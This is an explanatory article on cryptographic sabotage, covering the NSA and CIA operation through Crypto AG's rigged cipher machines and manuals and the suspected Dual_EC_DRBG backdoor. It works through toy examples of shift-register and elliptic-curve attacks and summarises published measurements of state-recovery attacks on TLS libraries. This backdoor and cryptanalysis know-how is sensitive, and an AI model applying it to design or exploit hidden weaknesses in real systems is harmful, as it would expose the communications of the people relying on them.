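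Customers therefore depended heavily on the manual. Hagelin had noticed that some of them chose poor settings, so he issued instructions for "proper usage". Anyone who controlled those instructions could weaken a customer's encryption by leaving out some of the advice, without touching the machine. The NSA had promised in 1955 to write the CX-52 manuals but did not, and by 1957 Hagelin had written them himself. He made a different set for each of his three grades, with secret marks so that the company could recognise them. In 1963 the NSA and the CIA agreed to rewrite the manuals so that different customers would understand secure operation differently.

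Crypto Museum compared two CX-52 manuals with the same document number. The one that came with a machine the French military police bought in 1963 describes proper use slightly better than the other. This confirms that customers received unequal advice, although the museum says only that some manuals "may have been rigged" and does not identify which customers got those.

Bad manuals did not reliably weaken the machines, because a country with competent cryptographers could ignore the instructions and work out good settings for itself. In 1965 Peter Jenks, the NSA cryptologist who also designed the company's first electronic cipher, modified the CX-52 itself so that it always produced a long cycle but its wheels moved in a way that the NSA could predict. The long cycle fixed the fault that the Norwegians had complained about. Hagelin knew about the weakness and kept quiet while Crypto AG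 advertised this version, the CX-52M, as more secure and customers ordered it in large numbers.

The trick worked because a keystream can have a long cycle and still be predictable. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on never repeats, but anybody can continue it. A customer who compared the cycle lengths of the CX-52M and the old machine would have found a real improvement and might well have recommended buying the new one.

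### How a shift register can be predictable

The next generation of machines replaced the wheels with shift registers. A shift register is a row of electronic cells, each holding one bit. At every step the bits move one place to the left. The leftmost bit leaves the register and becomes part of the keystream, and the circuit fills the empty cell on the right by adding the bits from certain cells. A small circuit can produce a very long keystream this way.

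The real designs are largely unpublished, so the following example is an illustration and does not describe any Crypto AG machine. Take a register with four cells. Number the bits of the keystream s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on, and let the circuit calculate each new bit by the rule

s(n+4) = s(n+1) + s(n) mod 2,

where "mod 2" means that 1 + 1 = 0. If the register starts with 1000, the first eight bits of the keystream are 10001001.

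Suppose an eavesdropper has correctly guessed the first eight bits of a message, perhaps because the sender always opens with the same greeting. Adding the guess to the encrypted text gives the eavesdropper those eight bits of keystream. The eavesdropper knows that the register has four cells but not which ones feed the new bit. The unknown rule must have the form

s(n+4) = a·s(n) + b·s(n+1) + c·s(n+2) + d·s(n+3) mod 2,

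where each of a, b, c and d is 1 if the circuit uses that cell and 0 if it does not. The eight known bits give four equations:

| Four bits in the register | Next bit | What the equation becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | a = 1 |
| 0001 | 0 | d = 0 |
| 0010 | 0 | c = 0 |
| 0100 | 1 | b = 1 |

So a and b are 1, c and d are 0, and the eavesdropper has recovered the rule. The rule gives the next seven bits as 1010111, after which the sequence repeats from 1000. This 15-bit cycle is the longest that a four-cell register of this kind can produce.

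Each equation here has only one unknown. Equations usually have several, but solving them together is routine algebra. Making the register longer helps little. A register with 100 cells can produce about 10^30 bits before it repeats, but its rule can normally be recovered from 200 consecutive known bits, which is 40 characters in the five-bit code that teleprinters used.

The attack works because the register only adds bits, which makes every equation linear. Designers therefore introduce nonlinearity, for instance by multiplying bits together. The equations then contain products of unknowns, and the simple method fails. An attacker can try to make the equations linear again by treating each product as a new unknown. Suppose the attacker knows the circuit but not its 100 starting bits. If the equations multiply at most two bits at a time, the products add 4,950 unknowns, which a computer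 can handle. Products of up to five bits bring the total to about 79 million unknowns, and the attacker needs a correspondingly large amount of keystream.

Nonlinearity does not guarantee security, and a saboteur can hide a weakness in it. Suppose another machine has three registers of 20 cells each. At every step the registers produce one bit each, x, y and w, and the machine outputs x + y·w. Trying every combination of starting positions would take about a billion billion attempts. But y·w is 1 only when both bits are 1, which happens about a quarter of the time, so the output matches x in about three quarters of the steps.

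An attacker who notices this can start with the first register alone, trying its million or so starting positions to find the one whose bits match the keystream about 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. A few hundred known keystream bits are enough for this. Subtracting x from the keystream then leaves y·w. Wherever the result is 1, both y and w must be 1, which gives linear equations for the other two registers. The output contains about as many ones as zeros, so a customer who only counted them would not detect the weakness.

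### The ciphers the NSA designed

Jenks's design also gave the NSA a shortcut, though he may have used quite a different weakness from the one in this example. According to Crypto Museum, the NSA had to build special machines, at considerable cost, to exploit the shortcut.

His cipher first appeared in the H-460, an electronic machine that Crypto AG released in 1970 and, after many faults, again in 1972. According to Crypto Museum's *H-460*, the machine's basic key is 25 letters long, which allows more than 10^35 possible keys. That is too many for anyone to try, but the NSA did not need to try them all. The museum owns an H-460 and is still asking for a detailed description of its cipher, which is on a board hand-wired with many insulated copper wires.

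The company also sold the T-450, which encrypted teleprinter lines with a similar cipher. The company's next family of machines, the HC-500 series of 1977, moved the cipher into software. Crypto Museum's *Hagelin HC-550 HC-580* describes how Motorola put another algorithm by Jenks into memory chips that controlled a small microprocessor. The cipher had two variants, and the NSA and the BND could break only one of them. Because the variants differed only in the contents of the memory chips, the company could easily sell machines of different strengths in the same case. Software also let the company alter a customer's cipher by replacing a few chips.

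### How much the NSA could read

Crypto Museum reports figures for the results, which it takes from the agencies' internal accounts.

| Date | Messages | Share the NSA could read |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | All intercepted cipher messages | About 57% |
| 1977 | The same, as estimated without the Crypto AG operation | 29% or less |
| By 1980 | Older mechanical Hagelin machines, such as the M-209 and C-52 | 82% |
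| By 1980 | CX-52 | 50% |
| By 1980 | Electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced | 96% |
| By 1980 | New machines from Gretag, the independent Swiss competitor | 7% |
| 1988 | Iranian messages | 80–90% (19,000 messages) |

Nobody outside the agencies has been able to check these numbers, and the people who compiled them had reason to present the operation as a success. The estimate of 29 per cent is especially uncertain because it depends on which machines the customers would have used otherwise. Some might have chosen Gretag, and others might have kept their old M-209s, which the NSA could read anyway. The figures also count a routine supply request as much as a negotiating position.

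Even after years of restricted sales and selective manuals, the NSA could read only half of the CX-52 messages, but it could read nearly all the messages from electronic machines it had influenced. This fits the view that designing the cipher was more reliable than hoping customers would misuse a strong machine. The comparison is imperfect because the CX-52 figure mixes several versions of the machine and customers of varying skill. The 82 per cent figure for older machines suggests that much of the NSA's success also came from customers who kept using outdated equipment.

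### Engineers who repaired too much

Most of Crypto AG's engineers did not know about the agencies, so when a customer found a fault, they tried to fix it. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, did so at least twice. In 1974 he repaired the MCC-314, which encrypted large volumes of traffic, after the Austrians and Yugoslavs discovered a weakness that the German cipher authority, the ZfCh, had built into it. By late 1976 he had also replaced the cipher of the CSE-280 for the Syrian army, which ended the NSA's access and led to his dismissal.

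The CIA regarded Frutiger as disloyal, while Crypto Museum describes him as an engineer who wanted the best for his customers. He claimed that he had knowingly cooperated with the agencies. That could be true despite the repairs, since he could still have found it hard to refuse a customer who had discovered a real weakness. If he did know about the operation, the agencies could not rely even on the people they had told about it.

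The problem continued after he left. In November 1978 the Yugoslavs showed two visiting Crypto AG employees, neither of whom knew of the agencies' involvement, how to break the MCC-314. The next month, two people from the NSA flew to Frankfurt with a replacement cipher that would satisfy the Yugoslavs. When they arrived, they learned that Crypto AG's engineers had already supplied one of their own.

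Mengia Caflisch, whom the company hired in early 1978, caused the NSA more trouble. She found weaknesses in several products and then designed strong ciphers, one of which went into the HC-740, a machine for encrypting data. When the NSA learned of it late that year, it quickly made a chip that would let it read the machine's messages, but it was too late to stop the first 50 secure units. The agencies decided these did not matter because they would go to banks.

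### Complaints from customers

By 1976 two customers, Italy and Egypt, had also discovered that the H-460's cipher was exploitable, and they demanded an explanation. Crypto AG took the machines back and fitted a new cipher, different for each country, which Dave Frasier of the NSA had designed. The new cipher was stronger, and a country could no longer use its own machine to decrypt a neighbour's messages. But the NSA could still read all the messages with more computing power.

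Egypt complained again in the autumn of 1978, this time about the T-450, which it had been using on high-level links during the Camp David peace negotiations. According to Crypto Museum's *T-450*, Egyptian officials told the company's head of research during a routine visit to Cairo that all shift registers were bad and so was the T-450. They were right about the T-450 but not about all shift registers, since one with well-chosen nonlinear parts can be part of a secure cipher.

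The head of research panicked and offered the Egyptians the newer CRT-320 instead. The NSA could not break that machine, so it demanded that he withdraw the offer. Frasier quickly prepared a replacement cipher for the T-450 that the NSA could still exploit. Meanwhile Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know about the agencies, had produced a replacement that the NSA could not break. After an internal argument at Crypto AG, the head of research went back to Cairo with Frasier's version and pretended he had invented it himself, and the Egyptians accepted it.

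In February 1979, probably after attending a seminar by the American cryptographer Martin Hellman, Spörndli found a weakness in the HC-500 series as well. An attacker could break these machines with just 100 characters of known text. The HC-550, one of the series, had 10^28 possible basic keys and a cycle of 10^54 steps, but neither number measures resistance to this kind of attack. Jenks had meant the cipher to last at least 20 years. It had been on sale for two, and customers had already bought more than 1,700 machines.

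Frasier designed another replacement, which stopped the known-plaintext attack and made the messages considerably harder for the NSA and the ZfCh to read. To install it in the portable HC-520, a skilled engineer had to solder three new memory chips onto the processor board. Caflisch broke the repaired cipher too, according to Crypto Museum.

In June 1979 the Argentine navy discovered the original weakness independently and summoned the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, to Buenos Aires. Argentina's military government was then killing dissidents by throwing them out of aircraft, and Wagner feared it would kill him the same way. He immediately offered Frasier's replacement. The CIA suspected that Frutiger had warned the Argentines, but nobody proved it.

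The Argentines accepted the new cipher, but they mainly wanted the ability to attack their neighbours' messages and a promise that Crypto AG would not tell those neighbours about the weakness. Their reaction helps to explain why the operation survived so many discoveries. A government that finds a flaw in a widely used machine has little reason to warn the other customers, because it can protect itself and read their messages for as long as it keeps the flaw secret.

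### Widman's replacement

By mid-1979 the NSA had lost both cryptologists who had designed and repaired these ciphers, as Frasier had died and Jenks had left the agency. Frasier's repair of the HC-500 had always been a stopgap, and the machines needed a cipher that would satisfy increasingly capable customers. Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the owners recruited around 1980, saw the remaining weaknesses at once and designed a full replacement.

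From 1981, Crypto AG installed the algorithm in all new HC-500 machines. It could withstand an advanced known-plaintext attack, the kind that had embarrassed the company two years earlier, but the agencies could exploit it just as before.

Argentina used the repaired HC-500 machines during the Falklands War with Britain in 1982. When it learned afterwards that American and British intelligence had broken its systems, it summoned Widman to Buenos Aires. The Argentines had also used two analogue voice scramblers, one from Crypto AG and one from its American competitor Datotek. Widman bluffed, telling them that the codebreakers had defeated these scramblers and that the HC-500 was safe because it was digital. The first claim was believable because analogue scramblers were notoriously insecure. After a long debate, the Argentines accepted his explanation and kept buying from Crypto AG.

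The Egyptians had, in effect, asked Crypto AG to investigate itself. A repair from a compromised provider shows only that the provider can stop the attack the customer reported, not that it can no longer read the messages. Whoever designed the weakness is well placed to stop that attack while keeping another way in. Egypt could have received either Spörndli's cipher or Frasier's for its T-450s. Both answered the complaint, and the Egyptians evidently could not tell that only one was secure.

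Crypto AG could also learn from a customer's complaints how much the customer knew, and those who knew most got the most convincing repairs. Egypt was still suspicious in Widman's time, so he asked its officials why. They criticised features of the machines that had nothing to do with security, and he concluded that they were guessing. After hearing Chile's complaints, however, he was convinced that it was close to breaking its own HC-500 machines, and he promised it a more secure cipher.

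Outside inspections did not necessarily expose the weakness either. In the 1990s, after Frutiger had secretly filed charges about rigged equipment, the Swiss federal police questioned members of Crypto AG's board and examined some machines, but found no evidence of rigging. The machines contained no hidden transmitter or secret switch, so the investigators would have had to break the cipher to establish that something was wrong, and then show that its designers knew of the weakness.

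By the late 1980s, the NSA was finding it harder to design ciphers that it could exploit but that would withstand academic scrutiny. Many governments had learned how to judge a cipher from the public debate about public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and some had begun building their own equipment. Crypto AG lost most of its Iraqi market because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production.

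## How the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor works

Using the suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG requires a secret trapdoor value. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the attack in 2007 but could not calculate that value from the published standard. By contrast, a customer who found a flaw in a Crypto AG cipher could also exploit it, as the Argentine navy hoped to do.

### Multiplying points on a curve

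An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain kind of equation. Cryptographers work with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime number. A small example is the curve

y² = x³ + 2x + 2 mod 17.

The point (5, 1) lies on this curve, because 125 + 10 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, and 1² is also 1. No point on the curve has x = 4, because the right-hand side would be 74, which leaves a remainder of 6, and no square leaves that remainder.

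Two points on a curve can be added to give a third. On a curve drawn on paper, you draw a straight line through the two points, find where it meets the curve again, and reflect that place across the horizontal axis. The same formulas work with remainders, although there is no longer a smooth curve to draw. Adding a point Q to itself repeatedly gives its multiples 2Q, 3Q and so on. For Q = (5, 1) they are:

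| s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sQ | (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |
| (19 − s)Q | (5, 16) | (6, 14) | (10, 11) | (3, 16) | (9, 1) | (16, 4) | (0, 11) | (13, 10) | (7, 11) |

The nineteenth multiple is a special point that behaves like zero, and the multiples then repeat, starting from Q. The two points in each column have the same x-coordinate.

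A computer can multiply a point by an enormous number quickly because it can keep doubling. For example, it gets from Q to 16Q in four doublings. Dual_EC_DRBG is normally used with a curve called P-256, which has about 10^77 points. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson et al., 2014) describes a program that multiplies a point on P-256 by a 256-bit number with 253 doublings and 50 additions.

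Going backwards, from Q and sQ to s, is much harder. Cryptographers call this the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. On the small curve, you can look s up in the table. On P-256, the best publicly known methods take about 2^128 steps, which is far beyond any existing computer.

### The algorithm

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, which anyone can read in the standard. Its internal state is a secret number s. To produce random bits, the generator calculates the point sQ and takes its x-coordinate, written x(sQ). It drops the top 16 of the 256 bits and outputs the remaining 240, or 30 bytes. It then calculates sP and makes x(sP) the new state.

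On the small curve, let Q = (5, 1) and P = (10, 6), and let the state be s = 2. For now, the generator does not drop any bits. Since 2Q = (6, 3), the first output is 6. The table shows P = 3Q, so 2P = 6Q = (16, 13), and the next state is 16. The next output is x(16Q), which is 10.

An eavesdropper who sees the 6 and wants to predict the 10 apparently has to work out that the state was 2, which on a full-sized curve would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem. The design therefore looks sound. According to Checkoway and colleagues, Dual_EC_DRBG is about a hundred times slower than the standard's other generators, even with every known optimisation, because the others use much simpler operations.

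### From one output to the next state

The attack relies on the relation between the two points. Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees an output, reconstructs the point sQ from it, and multiplies the point by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The attacker can calculate every later output from that state without ever learning s.

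In the small example, d is 3. The attacker sees the output 6 and puts x = 6 into the curve's equation. The right-hand side is 230, which leaves a remainder of 9, so y could be 3. Multiplying (6, 3) by 3 gives (16, 13), so the next state is 16. The attacker calculates 16Q = (10, 11) and correctly predicts the next output, 10. The equation also allows y = 14, but this makes no difference, because 3 times (6, 14) is (16, 4), which has the same x-coordinate.

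A designer can easily create such a pair of points. P is the usual base point of the curve, so the designer would choose a secret number e and publish Q = eP. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* explains that d is then the inverse of e, which takes almost no time to calculate. On the small curve, e would be 13, because 13P = 39Q, and 39Q equals Q after the multiples have passed through zero twice.

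Someone who holds the trapdoor value d and recovers the current state can predict later numbers but cannot calculate earlier ones, because that would require undoing a multiplication by P.

### Guessing the missing bits

The real generator drops 16 bits of each x-coordinate, so the attacker has to guess them. On the small curve, a similar generator could write each x-coordinate with five bits and drop the top two. The number 6 is 00110, so an eavesdropper would see only 110. The full number could then be 6, 14, 22 or 30, but 22 and 30 are too large for this curve. Putting x = 14 into the equation gives a remainder of 3, which is not the remainder of any square, so no point on the curve has x = 14 and the answer must be 6.

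Sometimes this check leaves more than one candidate. If the visible bits are 000, the number could be 0, 8 or 16. The curve has no point with x = 8, but it has points with x = 0 and x = 16. The attacker runs the generator forward from both and compares the results with the next output. The next visible bits will be 000 if the number was 0 and 001 if it was 16.

On P-256, the 16 missing bits can take 65,536 values. About half of these correspond to a point on the curve, leaving about 32,768 candidate points. The attacker multiplies each point by d, calculates the next output it would produce, and compares that with the actual next output.

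In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* (2007), Shumow and Ferguson report testing this on P-256 with a Q they generated themselves. Every time, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state, though this may have been slightly lucky. Thirty of those bytes come from the first output, which leaves only two for checking candidates, and on average about 0.5 wrong candidates should pass a two-byte check. Checkoway and colleagues sometimes had more than one candidate left, though never more than three. A few more bytes of output are enough to identify the right one.

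The calculation takes little computing power. *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor*, which Adamantiadis published in December 2013, includes a program that recovered the state from 30 bytes of output, again using constants he had made himself. The program took about 12 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor with a current software library, and Checkoway and colleagues reduced this to 3.7 seconds.

### Biased output

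Dropping only 16 bits also makes the output slightly uneven. The small curve has nine x-coordinates: 0, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 13 and 16. Suppose the generator picks among them with equal probability and outputs the last three bits. Both 0 and 16 end in 000, and both 5 and 13 end in 101, so 000 and 101 are each twice as likely as 001, 010, 011, 110 or 111. The output 100 never appears, because the curve has no point with x = 4 or x = 12.

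The effect on P-256 is much weaker but has the same cause. Each 240-bit output has 65,536 possible completions, and about half of them are x-coordinates of points on the curve. The exact number varies between outputs, typically by about 0.4 per cent, and outputs with more valid completions appear slightly more often.

Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen told NIST in March 2006 that the generator's output was more biased than a NIST workshop presentation had indicated. He called the practical impact modest but considered such flaws unacceptable in a generator of this kind. That May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, two researchers in Eindhoven, improved his attack and concluded from experiments that the generator was insecure. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the obvious repair, outputting far fewer bits at a time, would also have closed the backdoor.

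Shumow and Ferguson suggested that dropping half the bits would be reasonable. An attacker who knew d would then have to try about 2^128 completions for each output, which is as infeasible as calculating d from scratch. Dropping only 16 bits caused the bias and left few enough candidates for the attack to work.

### Whether anybody knows d

The trapdoor value, a number d satisfying P = dQ, certainly exists however the designer chose Q. The number of points on P-256 is prime, so every point on the curve is a multiple of every point other than zero. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting in a backdoor, and that they did not know whether the designer had d.

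Someone who holds d could prove it by predicting a generator's output, but a designer who doesn't hold d has no similar way to prove they lack it, because the points look the same either way. Outsiders' failure to find d is not evidence that the designer is honest, since they would fail whether or not the designer held it.

The standard did not say where Q came from. The designer could have removed most of the doubt by deriving Q from a published phrase with a hash function, which scrambles any text into a random-looking number. A designer who produced Q this way would not know d and would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find it, like everybody else.

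Every product that uses the standard points has the same trapdoor value, d, so an outsider who calculated it once could attack all of them. Checkoway and colleagues note that a saboteur could make the attack faster by choosing a d with a simple pattern of bits, but that somebody else might discover d if the pattern were too simple. A sufficiently large quantum computer could also calculate d, so the saboteur's advantage might not last.

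### Additional input and the 2007 revision

The standard lets a program refresh the generator by supplying additional input, such as the current time, when it requests random numbers. The generator hashes this input to get a number h and adds it to the state bit by bit, without carrying. If the attacker cannot predict the input, they cannot follow the generator from one request to the next. In the June 2006 version, even predictable input gave significant protection, although it would not normally be expected to.

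Suppose a program requests 30 bytes at a time. After an output, the attacker uses d to calculate the point sP. In the 2006 version, the generator still holds s until the next request, when it combines s with h bit by bit and multiplies P by the result. If it used ordinary addition, the attacker could find the new point by adding hP to sP, because (s + h)P = sP + hP. But combining bit by bit leaves out the carries, so 2 and 3 give 1 instead of 5. The attacker would need s to correct for the missing carries, and the attack yields only sP.

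In March 2007 NIST added a step at the end of every request, in which the generator calculates x(sP) and makes it the new state before combining it with anything else. The attacker can calculate this number exactly, combine it with a guess at h, and continue the attack. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* concludes that the backdoor had not worked against programs that supplied additional input for every block of output, and that the revision repaired it as long as the attacker could guess the input.

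NIST gave a different reason for the change. It wanted to stop anyone who stole the generator's current state from calculating the last number it had produced. The extra step does achieve this, but Project Bullrun objects that NIST could have done so by reordering the existing steps, so that the generator output a number and then immediately replaced the state. This would have been faster and would not have repaired the backdoor. Project Bullrun says it is unclear whether the repair was intentional.

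The revision made less practical difference than it might seem. The 2006 version was already open to attack whenever a program supplied no additional input, or asked for more than 30 bytes at once and revealed them. None of the attacks that Checkoway and colleagues carried out on real software depended on the new step.

### Attacking web connections

An attacker who knows d still needs to see enough of the generator's output. "On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations" (2014) tested whether this was possible in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Several of the researchers later helped investigate Juniper's firewalls.

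When a browser connects, the server sends a nonce containing 28 random bytes and often a session identifier of up to 32 bytes, both unencrypted. In the kinds of connection the researchers attacked, it also sends a public key made for that connection and keeps the matching secret key private. If all these values come from Dual_EC_DRBG, an eavesdropper who knows d can use the nonce or the identifier to calculate the secret key. The eavesdropper can check the result by calculating the matching public key and comparing it with the one the server sent. If they match, the eavesdropper can work out the keys that encrypt the connection.

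The eavesdropper can work from a recording made years earlier, without interfering with the connection. Some servers also prove their identity with signatures that each use a random number. An eavesdropper who works out one of these numbers can calculate the server's long-term signing key, even if a different generator produced that key, and then impersonate the server.

The researchers studied four software libraries: the C and Java versions of RSA Security's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and a government-certified version of OpenSSL. BSAFE used Dual_EC_DRBG by default, but users of SChannel and OpenSSL had to switch it on.

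Nobody on the team knew the d that belongs to the standard points, so they chose a random secret number, calculated a new Q from it, and put this Q into each library. This was fairly easy for OpenSSL because its source code is public, but they had to take apart the compiled programs of the other three. In BSAFE, for example, they had to replace tables with hundreds of precalculated multiples of P and Q. They then recorded connections made by the altered libraries and decrypted them. Anyone who knew the real d could attack the unaltered libraries in the same way.

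OpenSSL's version of Dual_EC_DRBG also had a bug that shut the generator down as soon as anybody switched it on. The library had passed certification anyway, because the bug did not occur in test mode. Probably nobody had ever used the generator in that library, although a manufacturer could have fixed the bug privately. The researchers fixed the bug and tested the repaired version.

The table lists the longest time each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors, and how many newer processors would be needed to finish the attack in one second on average.

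| Library and situation | What the attacker has to guess | Longest time on 16 processors | Processors needed for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits, at 30 possible positions | About 2 seconds | 16 |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes | 38,500 |
| SChannel, with earlier connections recorded | 32 bits | 63 minutes | 37,100 |
| SChannel, with only one connection recorded | About 34 bits | 3 hours 3 minutes | 106,000 |
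| Repaired OpenSSL, exact time unknown | 16 bits, then the microsecond | About 1 second | 3 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, exact time and process number unknown | 16 bits, then the microsecond and process number | 83 minutes | 44,200 |

An attack on the Java version of BSAFE would need about 2,400 times as many processors as an attack on the C version, although both came from the same company and used the same generator. The C version generates 32 random bytes for its session identifier, immediately followed by 28 for the nonce. It also saves leftover bytes for later use, so these 60 bytes always contain a complete 30-byte output and part of the next. The attacker does not know where the complete output begins, but can quickly try all 30 possibilities.

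The Java version reveals less of the generator's output. Its session identifier repeats 20 bytes of the nonce and adds a fixed 12-byte label, so an eavesdropper sees only the 28 random bytes of the nonce. Two bytes of the output are missing besides the two that the generator always drops, so the eavesdropper must guess 32 bits instead of 16. But the eavesdropper can use the label to identify servers that use this library.

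In SChannel the server creates its secret key before the nonce, so the attacker has to find the key using the nonce from an earlier connection. An attacker who has recorded only one connection has to start from the session identifier. SChannel alters the identifier's first four bytes before sending it, which roughly triples the time the attack takes. SChannel also calculates the extra step introduced in 2007 but discards the result, apparently by mistake. Because SChannel supplies no additional input, discarding the result does not protect it and makes the attack slightly faster.

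OpenSSL was the only library that supplied additional input, which consisted of the time to the microsecond, a counter, and the process ID. None of these was chosen for its secrecy, and all are fairly easy to guess if the attacker knows roughly how long the server has been running. If the attacker can't estimate the counter well, each unknown bit doubles the work, so ten unknown bits would turn the 83 minutes into about two months. But once the attacker has broken one connection, they know the counter and process ID, and breaking the next connection takes about a second.

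The researchers estimated that, for libraries other than OpenSSL, one attack typically used between US$0.00001 and US$1 of electricity. Almost anyone who knew d could have afforded to break a few selected connections. On a website about the study, Checkoway and six of his co-authors say that decrypting all intercepted connections also seems feasible for the C version of BSAFE. For the other libraries, it would depend on the attacker's computers and the amount of traffic.

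In April 2014, researchers published an experiment in which they generated their own parameters and recovered the generator's state. Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch until 2011, doubted that the attack was practical. In a talk that May, he said he had challenged critics to do the same in real life and that "No one has done it yet", according to Bernstein and colleagues.

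The study does not show how many connections were at risk. The team received usable replies from 21.8 million web servers across the internet. About 2.7 million appeared to use SChannel, but most of these probably did not use Dual_EC_DRBG, since it was not the default. Only 720 carried the label of BSAFE for Java. BSAFE for C, the easiest to attack, normally left no recognisable trace, so the team could not count the servers that used it.

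### Extended Random

In 2008 Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed a TLS extension called Extended Random. It would let a browser and a server exchange much longer random values than usual at the start of a connection. These values are public, and making them longer does no harm if the generator is secure. But with Dual_EC_DRBG, the longer values would give an attacker the bytes that an ordinary connection doesn't reveal.

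The extension helps the attacker most where a connection normally reveals only 28 bytes. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* calculates that it reduces the work from about 2^31 candidates to about 2^15, a factor of 65,536. Testing 2^31 candidates is practical for one attack, but the reduction matters to somebody who wants to decrypt millions of connections. The longer value also contains part or all of a second output, so the attacker can immediately check which candidate is right.

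Extended Random would also have made attacks possible when Dual_EC_DRBG used either of its two larger curves, P-384 and P-521. P-384 produces 46 bytes at a time and P-521 produces 63, so an ordinary nonce leaves 18 or 35 bytes unseen, far too many to guess. With a long enough Extended Random value, the attacker would see the whole output.

The extension would have added little to an attack on BSAFE for C, which already reveals a complete output. It would have helped more with BSAFE for Java, where Checkoway and colleagues found code for Extended Random and managed to switch it on. The library then produced the 28 bytes of the nonce and the extended value, normally 32 bytes, in a single request, making 60 bytes, or exactly two complete outputs. The times in the table do not include this shortcut.

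The proposal said that the US Department of Defense had asked for longer values because 224 random bits (28 bytes) were too few for high-security connections. Project Bullrun disputes this, arguing that the main danger would be a server accidentally using the same value twice. Even a server that generated a billion billion 224-bit values would have less than one chance in 10^31 of repeating one. Project Bullrun found no way that the extension improved security.

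The internet's standards body never adopted Extended Random. *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?* (Ptacek, 2015) counts it among five proposals that would have had the same effect. In 2014 it was unclear whether any product had used Extended Random. BSAFE for Java included the code but had it switched off, and the copy of BSAFE for C that the researchers examined did not contain it. But BSAFE's documentation mentioned the feature, and an earlier survey of internet traffic had found that about one connection in 77,000 requested it.

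Stronger evidence appeared in December 2017, when the software engineer David Benjamin was investigating why some Canon printers failed with a new version of TLS. The printers used BSAFE, which had given Extended Random the identification number 40. The new version of TLS used the same number for something else, so the printers misread the request. According to *The strange story of “Extended Random”* (2017) by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had worked on the 2014 study, this appears to confirm that RSA Security had shipped commercial products with the extension switched on. Anybody could buy these printers, which makes it less likely that the company had included the feature only for government customers. Green does not think the NSA was targeting printers. He suggests that the printers still contained the old software because manufacturers rarely update it.

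## How Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard, and what shows intent

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and NIST all approved Dual_EC_DRBG. Before NIST published its version in June 2006, people on the drafting committee already knew that the output was biased and that whoever had chosen the points P and Q might be able to predict it.

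### A committee that depended on the NSA

The project began in 1998 in a committee that writes standards for the American banking industry under ANSI. It met a real need, because NIST had approved only a few random number generators and the existing ones had known design weaknesses, according to Matthew Green's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). The committee made little progress until about 2003, when John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, joined and the NSA's algorithm entered the draft. Kelsey's December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, describe the project as having become mainly a US government effort, shared by NIST and the NSA with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency.

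NIST wrote its own standard, Special Publication 800-90, in parallel and with much the same text. It contained four generators, two from NIST and two from the NSA. NIST's outside advisory body, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (2014), reports in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* that NIST's staff concentrated on the designs they understood best, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. In an internal draft of the section on elliptic curves, Kelsey asked for "one of the NSA guys" or another specialist to check his text. Further down he added, "I'm really blowing smoke here." NIST had four cryptographers when it approved the algorithm, according to Kostyuk and Landau (2022) in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*. It therefore relied on the NSA to evaluate Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had supplied.

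NIST had some reason to trust the NSA. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, whose advice had been good before. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who took part in the 2014 review, credits the NSA with improving both the Data Encryption Standard's internal tables and an early hash function.

Few outsiders could check the banking committee's work. Its documents were not public, and Kostyuk and Landau point out that ANSI's membership fees kept most universities away, whereas academics normally examine NIST's proposals closely. They call the NSA's decision to start with this committee clever. That may be right, but the committee had been working for five years before the algorithm entered its draft, so the NSA did not create it for this purpose.

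Meanwhile, ISO was well advanced on its own standard, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It submitted a 153-page replacement based on the ANSI text, which it conceded was unfinished. The replacement included Dual_EC_DRBG with the same P and Q. ISO adopted the American approach, in what Bernstein and colleagues call a "rather blunt takeover", and published the result in 2005.

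### Questions about Q

Don Johnson of the software company Entrust gave the first public presentation of the algorithm at a NIST workshop in July 2004, which several NSA employees attended. He acknowledged that the generator was slow but said that it offered "increased assurance". The argument was that its security rested on a single well-studied mathematical problem, so a cautious designer who did not need speed might prefer it. This was reasonable, but it assumed that nobody held the trapdoor value.

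Three months later Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He wrote that it could also have been generated by a standard public procedure, "but NSA kyboshed this idea", and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Anyone who held such a private key would have the trapdoor value. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

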